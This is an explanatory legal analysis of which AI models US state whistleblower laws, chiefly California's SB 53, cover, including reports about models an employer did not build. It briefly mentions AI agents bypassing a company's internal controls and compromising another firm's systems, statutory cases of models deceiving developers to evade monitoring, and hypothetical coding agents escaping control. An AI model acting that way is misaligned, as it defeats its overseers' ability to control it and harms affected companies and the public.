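# Which AI models should whistleblower protections for employees cover?

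## What does it mean for a whistleblower law to cover an AI model?

A whistleblower protection law bars employers from punishing or silencing workers who report wrongdoing or danger through permitted channels. Many such laws apply to one industry, such as railroads or food processing, and most are older than today's AI systems. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models and includes a chapter on whistleblowers. A broader proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is before the US Congress.

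A law that protects AI whistleblowers has to specify which employers it binds and, separately, which AI models a protected report may be about. The model may not be one the employer built, since AI developers also host and use models that other companies trained, and most businesses that use AI train no large model at all. This is easy to overlook because the familiar AI whistleblower works for the company that built the model. But an engineer at a cloud company might discover that a competitor's model, running on the cloud company's servers, is helping a customer write malware. The law may bind the engineer's employer without protecting a report about that model.

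### The OpenAI exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The push for AI-specific protection grew out of a dispute over contracts at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported, in a passage reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison, that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he could lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

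Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but admitted that the provision should never have been in its documents (quoted in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

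Less than two weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know, and that confidentiality agreements kept employees from sharing it themselves. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks were "not yet regulated". They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against risk-related criticism and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism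 and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter called on companies, not legislatures, and focused on concerns about a company's own technologies, which was natural for people who had worked on them. Bullock and Arnold (2025) make a similar assumption in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* when they write that the only people able to identify a model's risks will often be those who helped create it. Neither text discusses employees who learn something alarming about another developer's model.

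### What the laws do

In the standard case, an employee tells the authorities that the employer is breaking the law, and a whistleblower law forbids the employer from firing or otherwise punishing the employee for it. An employee who is punished anyway can usually sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the job back. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. They depend on a patchwork of industry statutes, state laws and court decisions.

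A ban on retaliation protects workers less if they have already signed away the right to speak, so many of these laws also limit gag contracts. US courts generally enforce contracts that adults sign. They sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees will want to rely on that. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2026), the state's general whistleblower law, bars any employer "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting. An early draft of SB 53 used similar language, and the Institute warned that it probably would not cover an agreement with an individual employee. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds contracts to the list.

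The laws also name who may receive a report. Under section 1102.5, a worker may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 names the state attorney general, federal authorities and similar people inside the company. Neither law lists journalists. In New York, the attorney general has invited AI workers to use the office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

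Trade secrets are the main reason to restrict who can receive a protected disclosure. If the law protected every disclosure, the Institute argues, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine what it does, by hiring an employee with access to them. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret, but only if they do so in confidence, to an official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover a worker who reveals a trade secret to warn of a danger that is legal.

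### Reports of a violation and reports of a danger

A whistleblower can allege a violation, meaning that someone broke a law, or a danger, meaning that the public is at risk whether or not anyone broke a law. Section 1102.5 protects only reports of a violation. Other statutes also protect reports of a danger, and *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) lists several. Federal employees are protected when they reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Railroad workers are protected when they report a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith, and Illinois protects employees generally under a standard close to the one for federal employees.

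The difference is large in AI because there are few rules to violate. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US requirement that developers disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in testing may not have to notify anyone unless there is also a data breach, investor losses, harm to consumers or a sector-specific rule.

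Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with an invented company whose new model outperforms its competitors. An internal test shows that users can get the model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release it, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misstates the test results in public. An employee confidentially reports the results to a government agency, and the company fires the employee. It is highly uncertain whether the company broke any law, so it was doubtful in 2025 that the employee would have a legal remedy.

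SB 53 has since narrowed that gap. It requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state and forbids them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee may now have a violation to point to. But the act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the attacks in the example would do only tens of millions of dollars in damage. A real case raised the same difficulty in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it would have been unclear whether an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government was protected.

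A law that protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger does not cover vague fears, and Bullock and Arnold expect that it usually would not cover concerns about highly speculative future harms.

### Models, developers and deployers

California's definitions have become a common reference point. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

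That figure is a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and applies heavier duties above it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A company can estimate compute before training begins, but compute is a crude proxy for danger because it doesn't measure how widely people use a model, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. The working group concluded that compute works best as a first filter and should not be used alone.

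If a law protects only reports about frontier models, people outside the developer may not know whether they qualify. An employee of the company that trained a model may be able to find out how much computation the training took, but an employee of a company that rents the model often cannot, because the developer may never have published the figure.

A *developer* is the company that trains a model. Under California's SB 53, a *frontier developer* is one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and it is a *large* frontier developer if its annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. A *deployer*, in ordinary usage, is a company that uses a model in its own operations or products. Under SB 53, however, to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A hospital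 that uses a purchased model to draft letters is therefore a deployer in the ordinary sense, but it does not "deploy" the model under SB 53.

Companies can use one another's models in several ways. The simplest is to pay for access through a programming interface (an API), which lets the customer's software send requests to a model on machines the developer controls. A cloud provider may instead host the model and sell access to its own customers, in which case the provider's staff run the machines and may notice misuse before the developer does. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. These developers may have trouble seeing how their models are used, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests gathering usage figures from the companies that host them. A company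 with the weights can also fine-tune the model, training it further on its own data to change its behavior. The fine-tuned model is partly the work of both companies, so a law that depends on who "developed" a model needs a rule for when each company counts as the developer.

### The conditions of coverage

A whistleblower law covers a model only if several conditions hold at once. California's rule for reports of a danger puts most of them in one definition. Under section 1107 of the California Labor Code, a catastrophic risk is one that arises from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a foundation model". The table lists each condition with an example of a report that would fail on that condition alone.

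| Condition | California's wording for reports of a danger | A report that fails on this point |
|---|---|---|
| The law binds the employer | A frontier developer | A start-up's employee reports on the start-up's only model, which took 10^24 operations to train |
| The law protects the worker | An employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | An outside contractor reports what a safety test showed |
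| The model is in the named class | A foundation model | An engineer reports on a program that can only read X-rays |
| The employer has the named relation to the model | Development, storage, use or deployment | An employee reports on a model that the employer has never touched |
| The harm is of a listed kind | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons assistance, certain unsupervised conduct or loss of control | A tester reports that a model gives excellent advice on conventional explosives |

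The worker must also have reasonable cause for the belief and must go to a permitted recipient.

A broad definition on one line of the table cannot make up for a narrow one on another. The class of foundation models is very wide, but that does not protect a contractor who tests them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility, and an earlier version had covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The Institute for Law & AI used the explosives example to criticize an earlier draft, and the enacted list of weapons still includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of an employee who warns that chatbots can foster emotional dependence and contribute to psychotic episodes. That warning would probably also be unprotected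 because of the type of harm it describes.

### Four test cases

Because the conditions interact, the most reliable way to compare laws is to apply each one to the same situations. Suppose company A trains frontier models, company B also trains models, and company D only uses models that others have trained.

1. An employee of A reports on A's own frontier model. Tests before release show that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and A intends to release it anyway.
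2. An employee of A reports on a smaller model that A trained, below the compute threshold, with the same dangerous ability.
3. An employee of A reports on a model that B trained and that A hosts or uses. A may offer B's model to its cloud customers, for instance, or have B's coding agent at work on its own systems.
4. An employee of D reports on B's model. D might be a bank that has built its customer service on the model through paid access.

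Everything else stays the same across the cases. The employee holds whatever job the law requires, has good grounds for the belief and tells a permitted official, and the possible harm is grave enough to meet any threshold. Unless stated otherwise, nobody has broken a law, so the employee is reporting a danger. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the size of the model. Cases 1 and 3 differ in who built the model, but the employer is the same. Cases 3 and 4 both involve B's model, but the employer trains models of its own only in case 3.

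Section 1102.5, California's general law, treats all four cases the same way. It applies to employers in general and does not define an AI model, and its text does not require the employer to be the one breaking the law. In each case, it protects the report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the facts reveal a violation of law, but not if the employee can point only to a danger.

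## Does California's law protect reports about models the employer did not build?

Section 1102.5 does not protect workers who report a danger without being able to point to a violation. SB 53 fills part of that gap, but only for employees of frontier developers. As worded, it protects some reports about another company's model, as long as the danger comes from something the employer does with the model, such as hosting it for customers. The act could be read more narrowly, partly because it gives two different definitions of its central term.

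### Two definitions of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a transparency chapter to the Business and Professions Code and a whistleblower chapter to the Labor Code. The transparency chapter requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state. The whistleblower chapter protects employees who report dangers and violations.

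Both chapters define catastrophic risk, but the whistleblower definition covers many models that the transparency definition leaves out. In the transparency chapter, the risk arises from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". The whistleblower definition, in section 1107 of the California Labor Code, has the same phrase with "foundation" in place of "frontier". Every frontier model is a foundation model, but a foundation model can be of any size. Both definitions set the same thresholds for casualties and damage and cover the same kinds of incident (weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, and loss of control).

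The chapters also define "critical safety incident" differently. The transparency chapter counts unauthorized access to a model's weights only if the model is a frontier model and someone dies or is hurt. The whistleblower chapter counts such access for any foundation model, and property damage is enough.

The choice between "frontier" and "foundation" determines how large the model must be but not who must have built it, since a frontier developer can store or use a frontier model that a competitor trained. A court could therefore read the act narrowly on size and broadly on origin, or the reverse.

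### Who can report, to whom and about what

Section 1107.1 applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A developer's duties toward whistleblowers extend beyond the frontier model that brought it under the act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Any such count depends on training figures that companies might not publish.

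The section covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for a protected report or use a rule, policy or contract to prevent one. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

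That list does not include the company that built the model, unless it is also the employer. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model may want to tell the competitor, since that is often the quickest way to get the flaw fixed, but Section 1107.1 does not protect an engineer who does so.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- What the employer is doing puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", and the danger stems from a catastrophic risk (the danger ground).
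- The employer has violated the transparency chapter (the violation ground).

An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for both kinds of report and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

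### Reports of a violation mostly concern the employer's own models

Most duties in the transparency chapter apply to a developer's own frontier models. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework for "the large frontier developer's frontier models" and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of "its frontier models". Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents that involve "its frontier models". An employee who says the company broke one of these rules will usually be reporting on a model the company trained.

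The law could still protect a report about another company's model if the report concerns a breach of the rule against misleading statements. A frontier developer may not mislead anyone about "its management of catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk includes the risk from storing or using "a frontier model", whoever built it. A cloud company that is itself a frontier developer might therefore break the rule by misdescribing how it controls a competitor's frontier model on its servers.

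The duty to publish a transparency report is a less likely basis for protection. It applies before a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model", and deploying a model means making it available to a third party. Taken literally, this means a frontier developer that adds a competitor's new model to its cloud service must publish a report on it. But the report must include details such as the model's release date and intended uses, which the company that trained the model is better placed to supply. A court could easily conclude that the Legislature meant the duty to apply only to that company.

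### Must the danger come from the employer's own model?

The danger ground is a more direct route for reports about third-party models, because section 1107 refers to "a foundation model" rather than "its foundation models". The Legislature repeatedly wrote "its frontier models" in the transparency chapter, so it could have used the narrower wording here too. Section 1107 also includes "storage", which describes what a cloud provider does with a hosted model, and "use", which describes what a company does when it runs another developer's coding agent. "Deployment" may also help. Section 1107 borrows several definitions from the transparency chapter but not its special definition of "deploy", which applies only to that chapter, so the word presumably has its ordinary meaning in section 1107. The loss-of-control item on the list of incidents is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer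 or user", so the drafters considered users as well as developers.

Each of these words would still have a purpose if the law covered only the employer's own models. Developers store the weights of their own models and use those models internally, often before release. The "user" could be a developer's customer. The phrase "its frontier developer" also implies that the model has one, and a model from a small company does not. Another item in section 1107 describes a model that deceives "the frontier developer" to get around monitoring by "its frontier developer". The drafters of that item seem to have pictured a model inside the company that made it.

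But those possessives appear only in the provisions about loss of control and deception. The items on weapons and on unsupervised crimes contain nothing similar. Even the loss-of-control provision gives "or user" as an alternative to "frontier developer", and a competitor that built the model may be a frontier developer itself. On the text alone, the broad reading is better, because a court could exclude third-party models altogether only by adding a restriction that the Legislature left out. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which adds a little weight to the broad reading, though the two sides could disagree about what those purposes are.

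A more serious limit is that the *employer's* activities must pose the danger. Suppose a frontier developer's cloud division sells access to a competitor's model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The employer is plausibly contributing to the danger, because it gives customers that ability. Now suppose the employer only uses the model to summarize its own documents, and an employee notices and reports the same ability. That report is probably unprotected, because the danger comes from the competitor's decision to offer the model to the public, and the employer's summaries add nothing to it.

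A company that hosts an open-weight model might argue that its hosting does not "materially contribute" to any harm, because anyone can download the model. The act excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The company could not rely on that exclusion merely because another model gives the same answers, but it could still argue that its hosting did not cause the harm.

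A report that would otherwise qualify can also fall outside the act because of the type of harm it describes. An engineer might report that a competitor's model, hosted by the engineer's employer, is helping a customer write malware. The act covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here the customer is directing it. LawAI criticizes this restriction because it excludes even large attacks that a person directs. The engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5 and show reasonable cause to believe that the customer was committing a crime.

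### Must the model be above the compute threshold?

The text of section 1107 clearly covers foundation models and sets no minimum size. It is unclear whether the Legislature intended this, because it changed "foundation" to "frontier" in other parts of SB 53 a few weeks before the governor signed the bill.

SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models", mainly those that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Its whistleblower clause covered more models than the rest of the bill. In the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), employees could report that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical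 harm, "including a model that is not a covered model". The clause bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, but it did not require the employer to have built the reported model.

However, SB 1047 defined critical harm as harm that a covered model, or a derivative of one, caused or materially enabled. Under a strict reading, a report about a small model would qualify only if that model contributed to harm that a covered model also helped to cause. The clause's express reference to other models would then have almost no effect. A court might instead have used the definition only to judge how severe the harm had to be, but the bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide. The clause still shows that the drafters had considered reports about models outside the bill's main duties.

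The first full draft of SB 53 also set a minimum size for the employer but not for the model an employee could report on. That draft, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025), dated February 27, had a whistleblower chapter but no transparency chapter. It applied to developers that had trained at least one foundation model with $100 million or more of computing power. Their employees could report a danger from the "development, storage, or deployment of a foundation model" of any size.

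The word "use" was not yet in that list, nor was it in the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in April in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee wanted the people "closest to the development of this technology" to feel able to raise concerns, and it did not discuss staff who host or use someone else's model. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

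The transparency chapter was added in the Assembly that summer, while the original whistleblower protections stayed in place, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that by July 8, both chapters referred to foundation models and "use" had been added to the list of activities. The same version had new rules on risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, which is a plausible reason for adding "use". This weakens the inference that legislators had third-party models in mind, though the word is broad enough to cover them.

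Amendments on September 5 replaced "foundation" with "frontier" throughout the bill's transparency chapter, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The bill returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on September 11 because, as its chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explained, it had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor" (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). The committee's second analysis, prepared for that hearing and also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed the ways the bill had been narrowed to meet opponents' concerns, including "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold". The list made no exception for whistleblowers, but the whistleblower chapter that became law still refers to foundation models.

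This could be an oversight, because legislative staff often treated the two terms as synonyms. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 version, described "frontier" or "foundation" models as the largest and most powerful systems in development. The Legislature's analysis of the final version also equated the terms. The drafters had failed to remove an old term before. The February draft mentioned "covered models", a term from SB 1047, without defining it. The act's findings give some further support to the narrow reading. They include a wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and they add that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

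The final text of section 1107 suggests otherwise. It uses "frontier developer", a term that the September amendments introduced, so someone revised the section to match them. It also contains the same new exclusions as the transparency chapter, but uses "foundation model" in most places where that chapter uses "frontier model". Elsewhere the act plainly distinguishes the two, encouraging but not requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving "foundation models that are not frontier models".

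The findings are also compatible with the broad reading, because a rule that stops a frontier developer from firing an employee puts no burden on the small company whose model the employee reported. The drafters probably kept "foundation" on purpose. Even if they didn't, courts generally presume that different terms in one statute have different meanings, so a court would probably apply section 1107 as written.

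### Fine-tuned models

SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are harder to apply when one company fine-tunes another's model, because each has done part of the training. The compute count for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but the act doesn't specify whether the same company must have done both. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

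Suppose company B trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and company C fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The total is 2.01 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But C has used only 1% of the threshold amount. The phrase "the person has used" most naturally refers to C's own computing, which would mean C is not a frontier developer.

Now suppose B's model took 8 × 10^25 operations and C adds 4 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. If the law counts both companies' operations, the result is a frontier model. But on the natural reading, neither B nor C is a frontier developer, because neither reached the 10^26 threshold alone. No one would then owe the transparency duties for the model, and employees of B and C could not use the danger ground unless their employer had separately trained another model above the threshold.

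C's employees could argue instead that B's computing counts toward C's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. C would then be a frontier developer in both examples. But this reading would also let a small company take on the duties of a frontier developer by using a little computing to modify someone else's large model, which fits poorly with the Legislature's wish to spare companies behind the frontier. The argument is more attractive in the second example, where C did a third of the total training and pushed the model over the threshold.

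SB 1047 would have treated a company that fine-tuned a covered model as a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. In the first example, C's 10^24 operations would have fallen well short. In the second, C would have used enough computing, but the fine-tuning rule would not have applied because B's original model was too small to be a covered model.

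B's own employees may also want to report a fine-tuned version. In the first example, B is a frontier developer, and C may have removed the model's safeguards. B's "development" of the underlying model may have materially contributed to the danger even though C made the final changes. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked legislators to make clear that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model. The enacted bill contains no such rule.

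### Which employees can report a danger

Even a broad reading of "foundation model" helps only covered employees. According to LawAI, the term "covered employee" could include a substantial share of a developer's staff or just a small team. A broad interpretation could include everyone who works on information security, since they are in some sense responsible for addressing the risk that an outsider gains access to the model weights, which can be a critical safety incident. A narrower one would include only safety staff, or only those safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expected that the question might end up in court.

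This uncertainty is greater for third-party models. A developer's safety team probably concentrates on the models the company trains, while the people who notice problems with a hosted model may be cloud engineers, abuse investigators or the staff who negotiate with the supplier. The whistleblower chapter's broad definition of an incident helps some of them. A security engineer who guards a competitor's weights on the employer's servers is addressing the risk of unauthorized access to "a foundation model", so they have a good claim to be a covered employee. A programmer who sees a competitor's coding agent evade the company's controls may have no responsibility for such risks.

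People who are not employees have less protection, because the September amendments removed contractors from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this would leave auditors and red-teamers, who probe models for dangerous behavior, unprotected. The July 8 version had also barred large developers from silencing outside firms that helped them assess catastrophic risk, but the enacted text does not. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees.

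LawAI also sees an advantage in protecting only the employees responsible for handling serious incidents. They are often best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. That is a reason to listen to them first, but it does little to justify leaving colleagues who notice a real danger open to retaliation.

### Employees of companies that only use models

A bank, hospital or software company that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, so the danger ground does not apply to its staff, however powerful the model it buys. Section 1102.5 does protect them if they report a violation of the law, whether or not they have safety duties. For example, they can report that their employer's use of a model breaks privacy or consumer law.

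SB 53 created new offenses for developers, such as failing to report a critical safety incident. This gave employees of other companies more to report, because section 1102.5 does not require the lawbreaker to be the worker's own employer. SB 53 also expressly preserves section 1102.5, including the right of employees outside its definition of "covered employee" to report violations of the transparency chapter. A bank employee with evidence that a developer lied about catastrophic risk therefore has a good argument for protection.

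Such evidence will be hard to get. A bank employee may know that a model caused a serious incident at the bank, but usually won't know whether the developer reported it to the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. LawAI suggests that developers have a reason to tell their own employees when they file a report, since this avoids needless complaints to the attorney general. Developers have less reason to tell a customer's employees. Most of the reporting duties also apply only after harm has occurred, so an early warning may not reveal a violation by anyone.

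The bank employee can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must accept such reports from members of the public but has to review only those from developers. SB 53 does not ban retaliation for these public reports, so the employee would still have to qualify for protection under section 1102.5 or some other law.

The business groups that objected to SB 53 argued that existing law was adequate. They cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects workers who report unsafe working conditions. That section could protect a warehouse worker whose employer uses a model to control machinery, but it would not obviously protect a bank employee who worries that the bank's chatbot supplier has released a model that can help make weapons. In the bank employee's case, the people at risk are not the bank's staff.

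### The four test cases

The table applies SB 53's danger ground to the four cases. The first column of answers follows the wording of section 1107, and the other two show how the answers would change if a court adopted one of the narrower readings.

| Case | Does the wording protect the report? | If "foundation" meant "frontier" | If the employer had to have built the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A's employee reports on A's frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
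| 2. A's employee reports on A's smaller model | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. A's employee reports on B's model, which A hosts or uses | Yes, if A's hosting or use contributes to the danger | Yes, on the same condition, but only if B's model is above the threshold | No |
| 4. D's employee reports on B's model | No | No | No |

Case 2 depends on the unexplained difference between the two chapters, and the employee has the stronger argument. Case 3 depends on the facts. A's employee has a strong claim if A sells access to B's model and the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, or if B's coding agent escapes A's control and could cause harm on the scale that the act requires. The claim is weak if A's own use of the model is harmless and the danger comes entirely from what B's other customers might do.

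The report in Case 4 is unprotected however "foundation model" is interpreted, because SB 53 does not bind D. To protect such reports, the Legislature would have to extend the danger ground to employers that have never trained a frontier model.

### Reviews due from January 2027

Starting in January 2027, the act requires the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether people outside the developer can verify that a definition applies, which would matter to an employee who has no access to training records. It isn't required to review the definition of a foundation model or the whistleblower chapter's definition of catastrophic risk. But the whistleblower chapter takes its definition of a frontier developer from the transparency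 chapter, so changing that definition would also change which employers must protect their staff.

The attorney general must begin publishing anonymous yearly totals of the reports that covered employees have made, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The act does not require the attorney general to record whether the employer built the model, so the totals may not show how often employees report on models their employer did not build.

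## Which models do other US states' laws cover?

Illinois, Connecticut and New York have all enacted laws on frontier AI since California passed SB 53. The Illinois and Connecticut laws protect some employees who report a danger, but only if the danger comes from a "frontier model". California's whistleblower chapter uses the term "foundation model" instead. New York's law has no whistleblower section. Illinois and New York also have general whistleblower laws that protect reports of public danger in any industry, including many reports that the AI laws leave out.

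### Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act copies much of California's SB 53, including the harm thresholds, the kinds of incident and the definition of a covered employee. Section 20 protects covered employees of a frontier developer on the same danger and violation grounds as SB 53. They can report to the state's emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, or the same people inside the company as under SB 53.

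Illinois uses one definition of catastrophic risk throughout its act, including the whistleblower section and the transparency duties, whereas California has two. Under the Illinois definition, the risk must arise from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". The drafters knew the wider term "foundation model", because the act defines it and encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. An employee in Illinois therefore has no good textual argument that a danger from a smaller model counts as a catastrophic risk.

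An employee who works only on smaller models may not be a covered employee. That depends on whether the employee has responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, and in Illinois every kind of critical safety incident involves a frontier model.

Reports about another company's model are more likely to be covered, because the definition, like California's, includes storage and use and does not say who must have built the model. The act's definition of "deploy", which in Illinois also applies to the whistleblower section, fits a cloud company that sells access to a competitor's model. The argument for covering hosted models is therefore about as strong as in California, as long as the model is above the compute threshold and the employer's own activities pose the danger.

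A cloud engineer may have no way to find out how much computing a competitor used. But the act requires only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a danger the act covers, which includes a belief about the model's size. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks a model is above the threshold should therefore still be protected.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuned models are covered because, as in California, it is unclear whether the compute count combines training done by two companies. If it does not, a model that passes the threshold only on the combined total is too small to count, and an employee of a frontier developer that hosts it cannot use the danger ground. In California, that employee could avoid the question because the whistleblower chapter covers foundation models of any size.

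Section 20 also lacks a clear means of enforcement. Retaliation is not among the offenses the act lists as carrying a civil penalty, and the act creates no private right to sue. A covered employee who is fired will probably have to rely on the Illinois Whistleblower Act, the state's general law.

SB 315 amends that general law to bar employers from punishing an employee who in good faith reports, or threatens to report, "any violation" of the AI act. This protection is not limited to covered employees or to frontier developers, and it applies even if someone other than the employer broke the law. A bank employee with evidence that a model supplier misled the public about catastrophic risk would have a good argument for protection.

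The new clause doesn't specify a class of model, but the AI act limits it indirectly, because most of the duties a company could violate concern its own frontier models. The words "any violation" also leave some doubt about whether the clause protects an employee who honestly but mistakenly reports a violation. A court would probably protect that employee, because the good-faith requirement would mean little if only correct reports counted.

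### Connecticut

Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects whistleblowers employed by frontier developers. These protections took effect on October 1, 2026. Most of the law covers other subjects, such as AI companions and subscriptions.

The section defines catastrophic risk by reference to a "frontier model" but never defines that term. As Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* points out, the compute threshold is in the definition of a frontier *developer* instead. An earlier draft, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 5* (2026), used the term "foundation model" in the definition of catastrophic risk.

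A court could borrow California's definition of a frontier model, which would leave smaller models outside the law. It could also treat "frontier model" and "foundation model" as synonyms, because the exceptions to catastrophic risk still use the second term. The change from "foundation model" to "frontier model" between drafts favors the narrower reading, since legislators would have had little reason to replace a term with a synonym.

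The narrower reading is odd because Connecticut defines covered employees partly by their responsibility for incidents involving foundation models of any size. Under that reading, someone who guards a smaller model's weights could be a covered employee but have no protection for reporting that the model is dangerous.

Connecticut's law can cover a competitor's model, because the definition includes a frontier developer's storage, use or deployment of "a frontier model". But unlike the California and Illinois laws, it does not include incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. If a competitor's coding agent escaped the employer's control, an employee could report the danger only if the agent might also help make a listed kind of weapon, or carry out a cyberattack or a listed crime without human supervision.

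The protection is weakly drafted. The law bars frontier developers from having a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation against a covered employee who reports such a danger, but it does not directly forbid the retaliation. California's law lists the people inside the company who can receive a report, and Connecticut's seems to have turned this into a list of people whom the company may not authorize to retaliate. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) nevertheless describes the section as a ban on punishing whistleblowers, and a court might read it that way to give it some effect. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, paid to the state.

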